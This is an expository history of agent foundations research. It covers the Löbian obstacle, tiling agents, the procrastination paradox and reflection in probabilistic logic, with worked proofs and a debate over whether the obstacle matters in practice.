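# How agent foundations research found its open problems one after another, from the Löbian obstacle to logical induction

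## Agents that reason about themselves, and what it means to discover a problem

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and trust itself well. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The researchers had in mind future artificial intelligences (AIs) that could understand and rewrite their own workings. Between about 2012 and 2018, a small group found a series of problems. Several times, a partial solution to one problem exposed another. Each partial solution removed one difficulty in a restricted setting but left the wider question open. In debates about AI safety, people now cite this sequence as evidence that foundational research needs many steps in a row.

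Most of the group worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Much of the early work came out of workshops that brought a few MIRI staff together with outsiders. For example, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google wrote up one early result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned the questions into a research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Two of its topics recur throughout the sequence: how an agent can reason when it cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, and how it can reason about agents smarter than itself. Research continued after 2018, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which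 an agent keeps its properties as it changes.

### Why the researchers studied idealised agents

All of this work studied idealised agents, often with unlimited computing power, rather than running AI systems. Researchers usually justify this by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move in the way that each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, which is to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the finished games. The full tree is far too large to build, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that a programmer who lacks the idea of it would find it hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. They wanted a comparable description of the problem that an intelligent agent solves.

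The online announcement of an early MIRI draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, contains the same argument in negative form: someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power has no hope of designing a program that plays well with a finite amount. It also includes the caveat that nobody can be certain the analogy carries over to self-modifying AI.

One commenter objected that there might be 10<sup>10</sup> distinct models of a future AI, all about equally likely to come true, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The reply was that research has to start somewhere, and that a first formal model lets people state what it cannot do. That is a fair defence of formal models as a way of learning, but chess is an easier case than it looks, because Shannon knew the rules and knew that every future chess program would have to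 follow them. Nobody in 2013 had comparable knowledge of future AI systems. One participant in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, with an architecture very different from one designed for safety from the start.

### Agents inside their world

Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what is wrong with this assumption. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to images. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself,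 because he is not in the game.

AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works like Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment, meaning every world that some computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the worlds it considers could contain it.

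Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is one more fact about that world, and she has no controller that separates that choice from everything else. She is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about, is smaller than that world, and is made of parts that can change.

Two of these features shaped this history. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a full model of the world or work out everything that follows from what it knows. Its parts can also change, so it can improve itself or build a successor, and it then needs some reason to believe that the new version will still pursue the old goal.

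### Axioms, proofs and Gödel's second theorem

MIRI first looked for that ground in mathematical proof because, according to the *Tiling Agents* announcement, small risks accumulate. If, for example, an agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining its goals each time it rewrote itself, the chance that its goals survived a hundred rewrites would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Tests on sample problems leave some risk at every rewrite, but a proof leaves none if its starting assumptions are true.

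Those starting assumptions are axioms, and an axiom system is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(n) means the number after n. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rules. For example, we can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 by writing the second 1 as S(0). Then 1 + S(0) equals S(1 + 0) by the second axiom, and S(1 + 0) equals S(1) by the first, which is 2. Checking a proof takes no insight, and a computer can do it.

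Arithmetic can also express facts about proofs. Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number. The claim that a certain list of sentences proves a certain sentence then becomes a claim about two numbers, which Peano arithmetic can express. So for any sentence X, arithmetic has a sentence that means "X is provable", which logicians write as □X.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency is a fact about proofs, so arithmetic can express that as well, for instance as "no number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns this sentence. If an axiom system is consistent, is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then it cannot prove its own consistency. (An inconsistent system can, but only because everything follows from a contradiction.)

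This matters for an agent with a successor. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to be able to reason roughly as follows: my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, therefore my successor's reasoning is sound. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system never proves 0 = 1, which is false, so an agent that could prove its own system sound could also prove it consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. An axiom system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, as the MIRI post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, so if agents built successors in the most obvious way, each generation would trust less mathematics than the one before. The researchers named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's.

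### Probabilities on sentences

An agent that cannot prove a sentence may still judge how likely it is to be true. For example, the definition of π determines whether "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true, but a person who has not calculated the digit does not know the answer. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty by what would remove it. Thinking longer can reveal the digit, but not how an unseen coin landed.

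A reasonable first guess is that the 87,653rd digit of π has a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. The chance that it is not a 7 must then be 90 per cent, because exactly one of the two is true. Suppose a reasoner gave the second possibility only 80 per cent and was willing to trade at those odds. Anyone could buy a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7 for 10 cents, and a ticket worth a dollar if it is not for 80 cents. They would spend 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever the digit turned out to be.

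Coherent probabilities are probabilities on sentences that respect every logical relation of this sort. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, give the definition in three conditions on a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1:

- P(φ) = 1 for every provable sentence φ.
- P(φ) = 0 for every sentence φ whose negation is provable.
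- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

The rule about a sentence and its negation follows from taking φ to be something provable, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The probability of φ is then 1, and it is split between the case where ψ holds and the case where ψ fails, so the probabilities of ψ and its negation sum to 1.

Suppose the digit is a 7. A long enough calculation would prove it, so by the first condition a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has done the calculation. No embedded agent could meet that standard. Coherent probabilities describe what a reasoner should believe after unlimited thought, but not what it should believe until then.

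### Three events that share the name "discovery"

Asking when someone discovered a problem like this one conflates three events that may be decades apart: the difficulty exists, someone states it precisely, and people come to see it as important.

Reasoners with limited time have always faced logical uncertainty. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherent probabilities require knowledge of every logical consequence. Haim Gaifman formalised coherence in 1964, and L. J. Savage stated formal conditions that a limited reasoner should meet in 1967. This work was published decades before Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that a highly reliable AI would need a theory of logical uncertainty.

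The idea behind the Benford test, which appeared in 2015, is also much older. The test requires a reasoner to give the right frequency as its probability for sentences whose truth looks random to any fast method. *Logical Induction* traces the idea back at least to Savage's paper. The idea is that, without better information, a claim should get a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. This is easy to accept but hard to make exact, because someone has to specify which claims count as similar, and the 2015 work gave a precise version.

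Logicians already knew the mathematical limit behind the Löbian obstacle, since Gödel's theorem dates from the 1930s and Löb's from 1955. The MIRI researchers added the claim that this limit also restricts how far an agent can trust its successor's reasoning.

Any estimate of how long the chain of research was depends on which of these events we choose. If a problem dates from when MIRI took it up, logical uncertainty comes after the Löbian obstacle and might have depended on it. But logical uncertainty was first clearly stated about sixty years before the obstacle, so if we date problems by their first clear statement, it cannot have depended on it. The work on self-trust could still have shown why the old problem mattered for AI, or which version of it to attack, but that is a narrower claim and needs its own evidence.

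The relevant quantity is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of research steps that researchers must complete in order. Seven results that appeared one after another have a serial depth of seven if each needed the one before, but a serial depth of one if seven teams could have found them at the same time.

Publication dates also don't show which work depended on which. MIRI released its draft on probabilistic reflection on 22 March 2013. The Löbian obstacle had prompted that work, but the long draft on the obstacle was only out by early June, although Yudkowsky had already described the problem in a talk. The procrastination paradox is even harder to place. Yudkowsky wrote *The Procrastination Paradox* during or just after a workshop in December 2013, and he credits most of the work to earlier workshops. The table below therefore follows the order in which people usually tell the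 story, and lists the dates of the main documents. The last entry is based on *Embedded Agents*, the October 2018 post that opened Demski and Garrabrant's survey of four groups of problems.

| Step | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | Workshop in November 2012; draft by June 2013 | An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that a successor with the same proof system will act safely |
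| Procrastination paradox | Write-up from December 2013 | An agent that trusts its successors too easily defers a required act forever |
| Probabilistic reflection | March 2013 | A system can hold nearly exact beliefs about its own probabilities without contradiction |
| Logical uncertainty | Known since at least 1950; on MIRI's agenda in 2014 | A limited reasoner needs probabilities for sentences that it has not yet proved or refuted |
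| Benford test | October 2015 | A reasoner should give the right frequency to sentences whose truth looks random to any fast method |
| Logical induction | September 2016 | A computable way to assign probabilities to sentences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit |
| Later problems | Survey from October 2018 | Questions still open, such as how to reason about an action that the agent can prove it will not take |

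## How formalising self-trust exposed two problems: the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox

The sequence starts with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A tiling agent has a decision rule that approves building successors with the same kind of rule and the same goal. According to the draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original research, refined it with Bárász and Christiano at a workshop in November 2012, and refined it again at a workshop in April 2013.

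Each agent in the draft has a goal G, such as "nothing ever destroys the world", and a theory T, an axiom system that also describes the agent's surroundings. The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of the sentence "if I do b, then G". If it finds no proof, it does nothing. Building a successor is an action, so the same rule applies.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a similar agent with two parts. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action's expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes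 the default. The design resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

A programmer can justify this design in a few sentences. The agent takes either the default action or an action it has proved to be at least as good, so it does at least as well as the default, as long as everything T proves is true. The difficulty arises because Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to use the same argument about its successor.

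### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent agent is considering whether to build a child with the same goal, the same theory T and the same rule. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The child takes an action b only if T proves that b achieves G. (The parent can establish this by reading the child's code.)
2. If T proves that b achieves G, then b really does achieve G.
3. Therefore, every action that the child takes will achieve G.

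The parent can't just predict what the child will do instead of using this argument, because the child may be smarter than the parent and will act on observations that nobody has made yet. So the parent has to reason about all of the child's possible actions at once, which requires line 2 to hold for every b.

The parent has to prove line 2 in T, even though anyone who relies on T already believes it. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about its own proofs. For any sentence φ, a theory T at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ is true") only if it can also prove φ itself.

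The proof of the theorem is short. It uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because T is strong enough to check the proof.
- T proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then so is Y.
- T proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact stated inside T.

It also uses Gödel's technique for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, this technique gives a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". The argument then runs as follows:

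1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T also proves that line 1 is provable. It follows that T proves □L → □(□L → φ), and from there □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, so it can shorten the previous line to □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves □L → φ.
5. The sentence □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and together with line 4 this gives a proof of φ.

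If T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, as the parent's argument seems to require, then it does so when φ is "0 = 1". T then proves that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it can prove every other sentence. An agent using T could find a proof in favour of any action, including a catastrophic one.

Limiting the guarantee to sentences about the child's actions doesn't help much. Fallenstein and Soares point out that, in their design, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the child's default. It would be absurd for the agent to believe this, since the default is a safety measure.

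The alternative is to leave out the guarantee and use a standard theory such as ZFC, the axioms of set theory from which nearly all of mathematics can be built. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, which would mean the agent can't prove contradictions. But the agent then faces the Löbian obstacle, which is that it can't complete the argument for its child, even when the child is an exact copy. Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the same code as one more choice of successor, so their agent can't use the argument to justify keeping its own code either.

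### Trust that runs out

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus axioms stating that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus axioms stating the same about T<sub>1</sub>. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new axioms at each level concern only the level below.

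Three generations of agents could use these theories:

- Agent A uses T<sub>2</sub>. It reads the code of agent B and finds that B acts only on proofs in T<sub>1</sub>. The axioms of T<sub>2</sub> guarantee those proofs, so A builds B.
- Agent B uses T<sub>1</sub> and builds agent C, which uses T<sub>0</sub>, for the same reason. A didn't need to know anything about C. It knew that B would build C only with a proof in T<sub>1</sub> that this served the goal, and that was enough.
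- Agent C uses T<sub>0</sub> and would like to build a fourth agent that also uses T<sub>0</sub>. It would need T<sub>0</sub> to guarantee its own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out. There is no lower level to hand down, so the line ends with C.

Fallenstein and Soares give the same construction with ZFC at the bottom. An agent that starts at T<sub>7</sub> can rewrite itself seven times, and one that starts at a higher finite level can do so more times before it has to stop. Ordinals extend the numbering of the levels past all the finite numbers, but any strictly descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

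Each step down also leaves the successor able to prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that keeps growing new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but it can't prove the general statement covering all heights. T<sub>1</sub> can prove the general statement. So agent C would be unable to prove something that its designer could prove, which is odd for a process that was supposed to model self-improvement.

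### Two ways past the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless line of successors. One of their solutions was an infinite sequence of theories T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, each of which proves that the next is sound. The first agent uses T<sub>0</sub>, its child uses T<sub>1</sub>, and so on.

The obvious version of this idea fails. All the theories have the same form, so adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T<sub>0</sub> into a proof in T<sub>1</sub>. T<sub>0</sub> can prove this, so it proves that its own theorems are also theorems of T<sub>1</sub>. It also proves that the theorems of T<sub>1</sub> are true. T<sub>0</sub> therefore proves its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

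The draft avoids this by attaching a condition to each axiom. The axiom for T<sub>n</sub> is now that if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever T<sub>n+1</sub> proves is true. A computer can check the condition for any given n, so T<sub>n</sub> can prove it and the agent can build its successor. But T<sub>0</sub> can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. The trick of adding 1 to every index requires such a proof, so it no longer works. The resulting theories are consistent if ZFC is, and each is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

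The other solution, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for every generation. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its axiom is that, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. When a child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent whatever number κ stands for, so an outside observer can take κ to be as large as they like. It is much less clear what κ should mean to the agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe such a theory.

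Unlike descending trust, both solutions allowed agents an arbitrarily long line of successors that stay above a fixed level of mathematical strength. But with the infinite sequence, adding "the condition holds for every n" to T<sub>0</sub> would produce a contradiction, so T<sub>0</sub> proves that the condition fails for some n, which amounts to proving that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, T<sub>0</sub> has proved something false without contradicting itself.

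### The procrastination paradox

That side effect might look like a technicality about set theory. The procrastination paradox shows why it matters for an agent.

An agent has the goal of pressing a certain button at some time, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, the agent reasons like this:

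1. Suppose I do nothing now.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or do nothing again.
3. I will do nothing again only if I have found a proof that a later version of me will press the button.
4. What I prove is true. So in both cases, some later version of me will press the button.
5. Therefore I can safely do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it is in the same situation, reasons the same way and again does nothing, so it never presses the button.

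This outcome is expected if the agent's theory proves its own soundness, because such a theory is inconsistent. But the argument also works for the infinite sequence in the draft, where every theory is consistent. The agent at step n, using T<sub>n</sub>, can prove that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in T<sub>n+1</sub> that a later one will. T<sub>n</sub> also proves that the conclusion of any such proof is true, so the agent concludes that a later agent will press the button and doesn't press it now. Every later agent does the same, so each one follows its rule correctly but proves a false sentence.

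The theories can stay consistent because the false sentence, "Some later agent presses the button", has no deadline, so no finite record of agents that did nothing contradicts it. Logicians describe this situation with nonstandard models, which are structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, an agent does press the button, but at a step numbered by one of these extra numbers, which comes after every ordinary step.

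Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that this is unavoidable. Yudkowsky states their result as the Procrastination Theorem in the note from the December 2013 workshop. According to the theorem, if each theory in an infinite sequence of extensions of Peano arithmetic proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models, which means that none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. So if Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had chosen a cleverer condition, it would have led to some other false belief instead of the one about ZFC.

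The note credits the work to these three and Jacob Hilton. Herreshoff had also co-written the draft, so members of the same small group both proposed the repair and found its flaw.

### What the repair contributed

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button straight away. To justify waiting, it would need to prove that its later self will press the button, and the Löbian obstacle prevents it from finding that proof in the usual way. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

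The procrastination paradox appeared as a fault of agent designs only after some design had got past the Löbian obstacle. Agents using plain ZFC didn't show the fault. An agent whose theory proved its own soundness could justify any action, because such a theory is inconsistent, so endless delay was only one of many absurd results. Descending trust allows some delay, but an agent at T<sub>0</sub> has to press the button because it has no one left to defer to. The infinite sequence of theories was consistent and allowed unlimited successors, yet its agents never pressed the button, so the failure could be blamed on trust itself rather than on a contradiction in the axioms.

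The informal argument about the button doesn't use any of this machinery, so someone could perhaps have thought of it sooner. The draft also leaves two other problems unsolved, how to build tiling agents that reason with probabilities and how to build ones with limited computing power. According to a reply below the *Tiling Agents* announcement, both questions "would've made a lot less sense" without the mathematics of the partial solution. This suggests that the mathematics helps readers understand the problems, but it doesn't show whether researchers needed the partial solution to find them.

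Some readers doubted that the paradox was a problem. One commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argued that the agent's reasoning lacks a base case. Each agent passes the task to the next, and nothing in the argument shows that the passing ever stops. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent will press the button.

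The diagnosis is right, but a countdown limits the agent to a fixed number of successors, just as descending trust does. Parametric polymorphism represents the countdown with the parameter κ, which helps with the procrastination paradox but leaves the agent unable to prove how many steps remain. The paradox is therefore most useful as a constraint on solutions to the Löbian obstacle, which must allow an unlimited sequence of successors without allowing unlimited delay.

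One design met the constraint for a restricted class of goals. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) describes work done with Christiano at the same December workshop. The new sequence keeps the condition about ZFC, but each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, which is weaker than soundness. If ZFC is consistent, all of these theories are sound.

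Consistency is enough when the goal is something that must hold at every moment, such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that the world survives at every time t. If this were false, the world would end at some particular time. In a computable world, a long enough calculation would show that, and T<sub>n+1</sub> could reproduce the calculation as a proof, which would make T<sub>n+1</sub> inconsistent. T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, so it can also prove that the world survives. Fallenstein also shows that, beyond some point in the sequence, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, so successors don't keep getting weaker in that sense.

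The goal of pressing a button at some time has a different form, because no calculation up to a given time can refute the claim that the button will be pressed. The press might still come later. So knowing that the next theory is consistent doesn't show that its proofs about the button are true, and the argument for waiting fails.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that add up utility over time, as long as they discount the future so that the total weight of all later steps is finite. Events after a distant enough time can then change the total by only a tiny, known amount. The agent can therefore restate a comparison between two plans as a claim about every finite stretch of time, the kind of claim the sound sequence covers. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button early, but the result doesn't cover an agent that doesn't care when it presses the button.

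The table compares the designs by the number of rewrites that each can justify and by what happens to the button.

| Design | Rewrites it can justify | What happens to the button |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC with no added guarantee | None by the general argument | The agent presses it at once |
| A theory that proves its own soundness | Any, good or bad, because the theory is inconsistent | The agent can justify never pressing it |
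| Descending trust from T<sub>7</sub> | Seven | Some agent presses it, at the latest when the levels run out |
| Infinite sequence in the 2013 draft | No limit | No agent ever presses it |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | No limit, for goals that must hold at every moment | The argument for waiting fails, so the agent presses it |

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, thought MIRI was studying the wrong thing. In an online discussion in 2013, he pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs would be different. He also pointed to program analysis, where researchers routinely prove useful facts about what software will do, even though such questions are undecidable, meaning that no method can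 answer them for every possible program.

Steinhardt added that an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every move between regions that the new program might cause. Checking a finite list is routine. The AI would miss some safe improvements that it couldn't verify, but Steinhardt didn't think this was much of a loss.

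Christiano, whose own work was part of the dispute, agreed that MIRI had overstated the problem's significance. But he thought the comparison with undecidability was unfair, because for programs that search for proofs, Gödel's argument shows that the particular claims of interest are out of reach. He also argued that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to reason this way, so there was something left to understand. He would have accepted any method that gave an agent justified beliefs about itself, even one that didn't use proofs.

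Fallenstein replied that the Löbian obstacle concerns one specific step, from "my successor acts only on proofs" to "my successor acts safely", and has nothing to do with undecidability in general. This step fails even when the successor is a trivial variation on the parent. An undecidable question, by contrast, has no method that works in every case, but there may be methods that work in all the cases anyone cares about.

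According to Fallenstein, Steinhardt had relied on the same step when he suggested that an AI could accept only modifications that came with a proof of safety. Anyone who finds this reassuring believes that modifications with such proofs are safe. The AI needs to be able to draw that conclusion too, because its distant descendants will use designs that neither it nor its programmers can understand. Nobody can check the code of the millionth AI in the line in advance, so the only available argument is the general one that each AI builds only safe successors because its own builder did the same.

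Fallenstein answered the point about program analysis. To prove that a particular loop will stop, for example, one examines the loop and never needs the claim that the proof system is sound. Steinhardt's more basic complaint, that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that ran into the obstacle, was harder to answer. Fallenstein could describe toy models that did, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI, because nobody knew how to write down a realistic AI of any kind. The case that the obstacle was relevant therefore depended on a guess that an AI would need something like formal proof to be confident enough in a very long series of changes to itself. A defender of the draft, commenting on the *Tiling Agents* announcement, also granted that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on the obstacle would bring safe AI closer.

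By the end of the exchange, Steinhardt and Fallenstein had roughly agreed on where they differed. Steinhardt thought some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic would probably escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely.

Later work gives Steinhardt some support. According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents tile. Their own 2025 paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But an agent that gives up proof can still trust its successor too much. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system that Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the Löbian obstacle suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost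 the same form.

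## How replacing proof with probability exposed the next gap

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff kept proof as the agent's standard for action and looked for better axioms. Christiano proposed giving up certainty instead. An agent that can't prove its own reasoning sound might still hold accurate probabilities about its own beliefs, which might be enough for it to trust a successor that reasons the same way.

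Christiano brought this idea to a week-long workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. They spent the week proving that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work. The four wrote up the result as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a series of workshops developed the approach further, and Christiano presented it at Harvard that October.

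### Truth and probability inside a language

The paper starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in the 1930s, that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would be a formula True('φ') that holds exactly when the sentence φ is true, where 'φ' stands for the code number of φ. If a language contained one, we could build a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. An agent would need a truth predicate to state in a single sentence that everything it proves is true, so Tarski's theorem also limits self-trust.

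In the part of the introduction that MIRI published, Christiano and his co-authors discuss two standard responses. One is a tower of languages, each able to discuss truth only in the languages below it, which has the same structure as descending trust. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. They found the second response unsatisfying because nothing limits how many sentences are undefined, and these include many of the useful statements a system could make about itself.

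Their alternative was to add a symbol for probability instead of truth. They begin with a language L and a theory T, such as ZFC, and extend L with a new symbol P to get a larger language L'. There are now two things called P:

- P(φ) is the probability that the reasoner actually gives to φ.
- P('φ') is an expression inside the language, which the reasoner uses to talk about that probability.

The reasoner's probabilities have to be coherent. Nate Soares explains in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* (2013) that probabilities are coherent if they come from spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T, the structures in which its axioms hold. P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. Coherence alone doesn't make the two uses of P agree, so a reasoner could be certain of φ and also certain that it was not certain of φ.

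### The reflection principle

A reflection principle is a rule by which a reasoning system's statements about its own beliefs match those beliefs. The paper's principle covers every sentence φ of L' and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.7 must be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

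That small allowance is enough to deal with the probabilistic version of the liar. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1/2, so that G is true if its own probability is below one half. There are three cases:

- Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that P('G') < 1/2. That is what G means, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that P('G') > 1/2, so it is certain that G is false and P(G) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
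- Suppose P(G) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is certain that P('G') lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and in every smaller open interval around 1/2. None of these intervals settles whether P('G') is below 1/2, so the reasoner can give that claim a probability of 1/2. This is the probability of G, so there is no contradiction.

The principle has to use open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. If it used closed intervals, we could set both a and b to 1/2. The reasoner would then be certain that P('G') was exactly 1/2, and therefore that G was false. The third case would then fail as well.

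The principle can also hold in only one direction. Suppose we added the converse, so that whenever the reasoner was certain that its probability for φ lay between a and b, the probability did lie between them. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. So P(H) must be 1. But then the reasoner is certain that P('H') < 1, and by the converse P(H) is below 1. So no assignment of probabilities can satisfy both directions.

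Under the one-way principle, the reasoner is certain of H and also certain that its probability for H is slightly less than 1. The second belief is false, but the error is smaller than any positive rational number. The paper concludes that the liar's paradox can be overcome "by tolerating an infinitesimal error".

Because of this error, in every model the reasoner gives weight to, the gap between P('H') and 1 is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Such a gap can exist only in a nonstandard model, like those of the theories in the procrastination paradox. The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that all coherent probabilities that satisfy the principle have this property, and credits the result to Fallenstein.

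### Why such probabilities exist

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that some probability assignment satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence at once, which avoiding one paradox doesn't show.

A fixed point of a function f is an input x that the function leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. If a function takes numbers from 0 to 1 and returns numbers from 0 to 1, its graph starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it. If the function is also continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the graph must meet the diagonal at some x, which is a fixed point. A graph with a jump can pass from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

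The sentence G shows how this applies to beliefs. Suppose we tell the reasoner that its probability for G is exactly x, then ask it for that probability. If x is below 1/2, G is true and the answer is 1. If x is 1/2 or more, G is false and the answer is 0. The graph of answers jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2, so the answer never equals x. Now suppose we tell the reasoner only which open intervals contain x. When x is 1/2, these intervals allow any answer from 0 to 1. This adds a vertical line to the graph at the jump, and that line includes the point where the answer is also 1/2.

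The general proof does the same for all sentences together:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T.
2. For an assignment Q in A, list every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b that correctly describes Q.
3. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to everything on the list.
4. Find an assignment that belongs to its own set f(Q). It is certain of every statement on the list that describes it, which is what the reflection principle requires.

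Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers functions like f, whose outputs are sets instead of single points. It requires each set f(Q) to be non-empty and convex, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Both conditions hold. The set f(Q) is non-empty because we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as Q.

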